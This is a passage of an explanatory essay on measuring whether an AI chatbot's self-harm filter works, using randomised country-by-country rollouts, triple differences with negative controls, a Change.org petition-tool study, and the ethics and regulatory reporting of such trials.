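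The lottery also allows a permutation test. The company can redraw the lottery thousands of times on a computer and count how often chance alone produces an estimate as large as the real one. These sets have about 270 billion possible orders, so the number of orders doesn't limit how small the p-value can be.

Mistakes in the analysis can still distort the result when a measure is introduced in random order. Chicago sent police officers on a training course in random order, and the original study found large falls in complaints and the use of force. Roth and Sant'Anna found a statistical error that had inflated those results, and corrected it with the original researchers. The corrected analysis found no significant effect on complaints, but couldn't rule out a reduction of up to 33%.

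They then narrowed that range with a different estimator. In the simplest case, with one period before the measure and one after, it is

effect = later gap between the groups − β × earlier gap.

Difference-in-differences sets β to 1, meaning it subtracts the full earlier gap between the groups from the later one. When the rollout order is random, the earlier gap is due to chance, so any β gives an unbiased estimate and the analyst can choose the one with the least noise. In one study, this method was precise enough to rule out any reduction in complaints above 13%. The theory behind it assumes many units, so the gain in precision will probably be less reliable for a company with 24 countries.

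Officials may also want exceptions to the lottery. Joag, Ambrosio and colleagues (2019), in *Ethical issues in the design and conduct of stepped-wedge cluster randomized trials*, describe two staged health programmes in which the first area to start was not chosen at random. In Guatemala it was chosen for logistical reasons, and in India policymakers and community leaders chose it. If a government insists on going first, the company can release the filter there first and leave that country out of the randomised comparison.

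In any month, the comparison group is the countries still waiting for the filter, as in the methods for staggered adoption. The first four countries have a comparison group for five months, but the fifth wave has one for only a month. From the sixth month every country has the filter, so the company can't use this design to find out whether it still works a year later.

Finally, the company states what would count as failure. Suppose it decides that a reduction of less than 10% wouldn't justify the filter. The filter succeeds if the whole 95% confidence interval for the reduction lies above 10%, and fails if the whole interval lies below it. The company has to report any other result as inconclusive. It should also set a limit on mistaken refusals, because a filter that blocks every reply to a distressed person would score perfectly on the main outcome.

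Engineers will want to improve the filter as they learn. Prost, Binik and colleagues (2015), in *Logistic, ethical, and political dimensions of stepped wedge trials*, interviewed researchers who had run staged trials. One team in Burkina Faso kept adjusting the publicity for a health insurance scheme, which may have affected its results. Another wrote down in advance what it would do at each site and when, to resist making changes along the way. An AI company can't leave a dangerous bug in place for months, but it can release each fix on the same day in every country that has the filter, and record the version. The estimate will then be of the effect of a filter that improved during the trial.

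### Incidents that the filter can't affect

A lottery can't separate the filter's effect from the effect of anything released with it. If the app update that carries the filter also changes how the chatbot remembers conversations, both changes arrive in the same countries on the same day. The company can look for this problem with a negative control. According to *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026), the control must be an outcome that the filter doesn't influence but that is open to the same biases as the main outcome.

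It is hard to meet both conditions at once. The filter is very unlikely to affect replies that help with tax fraud, but few of the other things that change self-harm replies would affect those either. Replies that encourage violence against other people are a closer match, since long and emotional conversations may produce both kinds, but the filter might block some of the violent ones by accident. The company can check this before the release by running the filter over stored replies that encourage violence and counting how many it blocks. If it blocks almost none, these replies are a reasonable control.

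The two kinds of incident must also be about equally likely to be recorded. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* (Núñez and Matthews, 2025) discusses a study of whether statins cause diabetes that used stomach ulcers as the control. People usually see a doctor about an ulcer because it hurts, but doctors often find diabetes through routine screening. Statin users may get more screening, and that wouldn't show in the ulcer figures. Similarly, users who learn to disguise requests about self-harm have no reason to disguise requests about violence. Only a check of conversations that the classifier didn't flag would reveal this.

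Suppose the company finds these rates per million accounts per month:

| Replies that encourage | Countries | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | With the filter | 60 | 36 | −24 |
| Self-harm | Still waiting | 50 | 46 | −4 |
| Violence | With the filter | 40 | 33 | −7 |
| Violence | Still waiting | 35 | 34 | −1 |

The difference-in-differences is −20 for self-harm. For violence it is −6, although the filter doesn't block those replies, so something else probably improved in the countries that received it. A triple difference subtracts the second figure from the first. If ΔS and ΔV are the changes in the self-harm and violence rates, and T and C stand for the countries with the filter and those still waiting,

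effect = (ΔS_T − ΔS_C) − (ΔV_T − ΔV_C) = (−24 + 4) − (−7 + 1) = −14.

This comparison removes the effect of anything that changed both kinds of reply equally in the countries with the filter, such as the new memory feature, or that changed self-harm replies equally in every country. It doesn't remove the effect of something that changed only self-harm replies, and only in the countries with the filter, such as the suicide of a national celebrity.

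*Decomposing Triple-Differences Regression under Staggered Adoption* (2023) describes the assumption behind the subtraction, which is that the main comparison and the placebo comparison have the same error. Here, whatever lowered the violence rate by 6 must also have lowered the self-harm rate by 6. *Causal progress with imperfect placebo treatments and outcomes* (2023) relaxes assumptions of this kind by letting one error be a multiple of the other. If the self-harm error is k times the violence error, the effect is −20 + 6k. The effect is −17 when k is 0.5 and −8 when k is 2, and it reaches zero only when k is about 3.3.

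The company wants to know the percentage reduction, so its plan divides the relative change in self-harm by the relative change in violence. The self-harm rate fell to 0.65 times the rate predicted from the waiting countries, and the violence rate fell to 0.85 times its predicted rate. Dividing 0.65 by 0.85 gives about 0.77, a reduction of 23%. If the confidence interval ran from 12% to 33%, the filter would pass.

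If the two comparisons are equally noisy and their errors are unrelated, the correction increases the standard error by about 40%. If the filter does block some violent replies, the correction also subtracts part of the filter's own benefit. The company should choose between the double and the triple difference before seeing the control, because choosing afterward would bring back the selection problem that Roth found in tests of earlier trends. A control that doesn't change doesn't guarantee an unbiased comparison, because two opposite biases can cancel, as the methods article *Negative controls* explains.

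When a measure is released in stages, an ordinary staggered comparison typically pools all the groups still waiting for it. *Better Understanding Triple Differences Estimators* (Ortiz-Villavicencio and Sant'Anna, 2025) shows that this pooling can bias a triple difference. Suppose the self-harm and violence rates both rose by 4 in waiting country X and stayed flat in waiting country Y. Either country alone correctly shows no gap between the two kinds of reply. But if X has three quarters of the weight in the self-harm average and one quarter in the violence average, the pooled rates rise by 3 and 1, which creates a false gap of 2. Calculating a separate estimate against each waiting group and then combining the estimates avoids this bias.

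### Australia and the petition writer

Researchers have already used a country-by-country release of an AI product for a study of this kind, although the product was not a safeguard. In 2023 the petition site Change.org added a tool that drafts petitions from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada had full access from October, and Australia got it in late December. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026) used Australia as the comparison group for the eleven weeks in between. They registered their main analysis in advance and left out the preceding 26 weeks, when the site was testing the tool on users they couldn't identify.

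The tool made the median petition about 54 words (49%) longer and made petitions more alike. The share that received a comment within 30 days changed by −2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.3). So there was no sign that the tool helped petitions succeed, though independent raters judged petitions from writers with access to it to be better written and more persuasive.

The study measured the effect of having access to the tool, because nobody could tell reliably who had used it. The same measure works for a safeguard, since a regulator wants to know what happens when a company switches it on. Corpus and colleagues also found that Australia was a good match for only some outcomes. The number of people writing petitions had followed different trends in the four countries before the tool was introduced, so they didn't use difference-in-differences for that outcome.

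The result about wording is much better supported than the result about success. The change in length was large, and a detector built for this particular tool classed more than half of the petitions written with access as AI-generated. The result about success assumes that, without the tool, success rates in Australia would have changed as they did in the other three countries that autumn. Australia held a national referendum on 14 October 2023, which could have changed what people petitioned about and how readily others responded. A synthetic control that added New Zealand and India gave consistent results, which lends the finding some support. But the main standard errors group the data by month, although the site assigned access by country, and with only four countries a permutation test couldn't produce a p-value below 0.25.

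Eleven weeks may also be too short for readers to grow suspicious of petitions that all sound alike, or for chatbot users to learn to bypass a filter.

### Model updates released at the same time

AI companies change their products constantly. When OpenAI updated its model in October 2025, it had recently expanded access to crisis hotlines, begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. Several of these changes arrived during the period over which it reported a reduction in failing replies about suicide, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

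The company in the example can avoid most of this by sending all its other updates to all 24 countries on the same day. An update that lowers the incident rate by the same percentage everywhere then cancels out of the comparison. The filter may work better or worse with the new model, though, so the company should report results for each model separately if it has enough incidents. If it can't hold an update back, it can give the update its own random release order, so that some countries have only the filter and others only the update.

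Other safeguards need the same treatment. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), ChatGPT began in January 2026 to estimate which accounts belong to people under 18 and to show those accounts less of several kinds of content, including depictions of self-harm. The European Union rollout was due some weeks later because of regional requirements. If such a system reached half of the 24 countries during the study, its effect could easily be mistaken for the filter's.

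A developer has no good way to isolate the effect of a safeguard that is part of the model. In OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the October model scored better than its predecessor on self-harm, but also on most other subjects. On a scale where higher is better, its score for sexual exploitation rose from 0.785 to 0.910 and its score for non-violent crime from 0.720 to 0.800. Retraining can change almost any kind of reply, so no incident type is safe to use as a negative control. The company can still compare countries with and without the new model, but this would measure the effect of the whole model, not of its safety training alone.

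### Users who adapt or leave

Some users will rephrase their requests until a dangerous reply gets through. The study should count these replies because they are part of the filter's real effect. Other users may connect through a country that doesn't have the filter yet, which would raise the rate there and exaggerate the benefit. Assigning accounts to the country where they were used before the filter's release keeps those incidents in the right group.

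People who move to another company's chatbot are a harder problem. Their accounts stay on the list and record no incidents, so the filter appears to have protected them. The company can report how many listed accounts became inactive in each group. If 5% more did so in countries with the filter, and those accounts had produced a fifth of the incidents, much of the apparent benefit could be incidents moving to other chatbots. Conversation histories donated by users could show where some of them went. The company can't see what happens on a rival's service, but a regulator could ask several developers for incident counts from the same countries and months.

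### When no comparison countries remain

If the company releases the filter worldwide in a day, it has no waiting countries to compare against, but it still has the negative control. Comparing the two kinds of reply in the countries with the filter gives −24 − (−7) = −17 in the example. That differs from the triple difference of −14 because self-harm replies were falling faster than violent ones even without the filter, by 3 per million, and the company couldn't know this. The company can also run the filter over stored replies from the month before and count how many it would have blocked. This count leaves out how users would have responded, but it doesn't depend on trends. If the company has deleted its earlier logs, neither method is possible and there is no substitute.

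If only one developer has a filter of this kind, a regulator will struggle to find out whether such filters work in general. With five other developers for comparison, the smallest possible p-value is 1 in 6. Comparing 24 countries gives a better estimate for that one company, but they all share its model and engineers, so a regulator can't infer that the filter would work on a rival's chatbot. Medical researchers often neglect the problem of having few groups. Feng and colleagues found 20 papers that calculated uncertainty at the right level, but only 6 of them had enough groups or used a method suited to a small number. More developers have to adopt the filter before anyone can answer the general question, and a regulator that planned to require it could assign their starting dates at random.

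### Is it right to make some countries wait?

If the filter works, people in the last four countries go without it for five months. Suppose each group of four countries has 10 million accounts, and the filter prevents 14 replies encouraging self-harm per million accounts each month. The six groups' delays add up to 15 months, so there would be about 2,100 more of these replies than with a worldwide release on the first day.

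Researchers often defend delaying a measure for some groups by saying that everybody gets it eventually. Prost and colleagues reject this defence, arguing that if it is wrong to deny people something that works, promising to provide it later doesn't justify the delay. Some people will also miss out entirely. In the Guatemalan programme to make childbirth safer, mothers who gave birth before their district's turn never benefited. Similarly, a filter introduced in the sixth month can't help someone through a crisis in the second.

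A better defence is that nobody yet knows whether the filter does more good than harm. It might cut off conversations that were keeping someone safe, or fail in languages its engineers tested less. The countries that wait may therefore be better off, and a staged release limits the damage. There is also a practical argument. If a company has to release in stages anyway, because it needs local hotline numbers or translations, setting the order by lottery doesn't lengthen the average wait and produces much better evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Prost and colleagues call this practical argument powerful, yet only 1 of the 31 trial reports they examined used it, while 13 relied on the promise that everyone would benefit eventually.

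Neither defence applies to a company that already has good evidence of a large benefit and could release the filter everywhere immediately. That company should release it and accept the weaker comparison. Otherwise, a company should release the filter as fast as it safely can and let an independent group see the results each month, with rules agreed in advance for stopping the filter or releasing it everywhere. Joag and colleagues argue that staged trials meant to inform others are research and need ethical review and public registration, even when organisers consider them routine improvement. Registration also makes it harder to hide a filter's failure.

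### What an outsider would need

Corpus and colleagues could study Change.org without its permission because petitions and comments are public. A chatbot's conversations are private, and the developer holds the logs, the account list and the release dates. An outsider couldn't check the result through the reporting laws in California and the EU, because they cover only the most serious incidents and don't supply the exposure figures. McGregor describes a bill introduced in Congress in June 2026, H.R. 9333, that would define terms from "vulnerability" to "catastrophe" and create a path to federal reporting. The definitions would help make counts consistent, but an outsider would still need to know how many people used each product, where, and with which safeguards.

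The comparison requires only a small table, with no conversations in it. For two kinds of incident in 24 countries over a year, the table would hold 576 monthly incident counts, along with the number of listed accounts and the date each country got the filter. The company could file its plan with a regulator before the first release, hold the lottery in front of a witness and publish the table at the end. An auditor bound by confidentiality would then check random samples of conversations, including ones that the classifier had passed as harmless.

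Companies that fear lawsuits have little reason to volunteer counts of a filter's failures. Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems in other industries try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. American aviation authorities run at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers. A regulator that wants honest counts may have to promise not to base fines on them, and make reporting compulsory only for the worst incidents.
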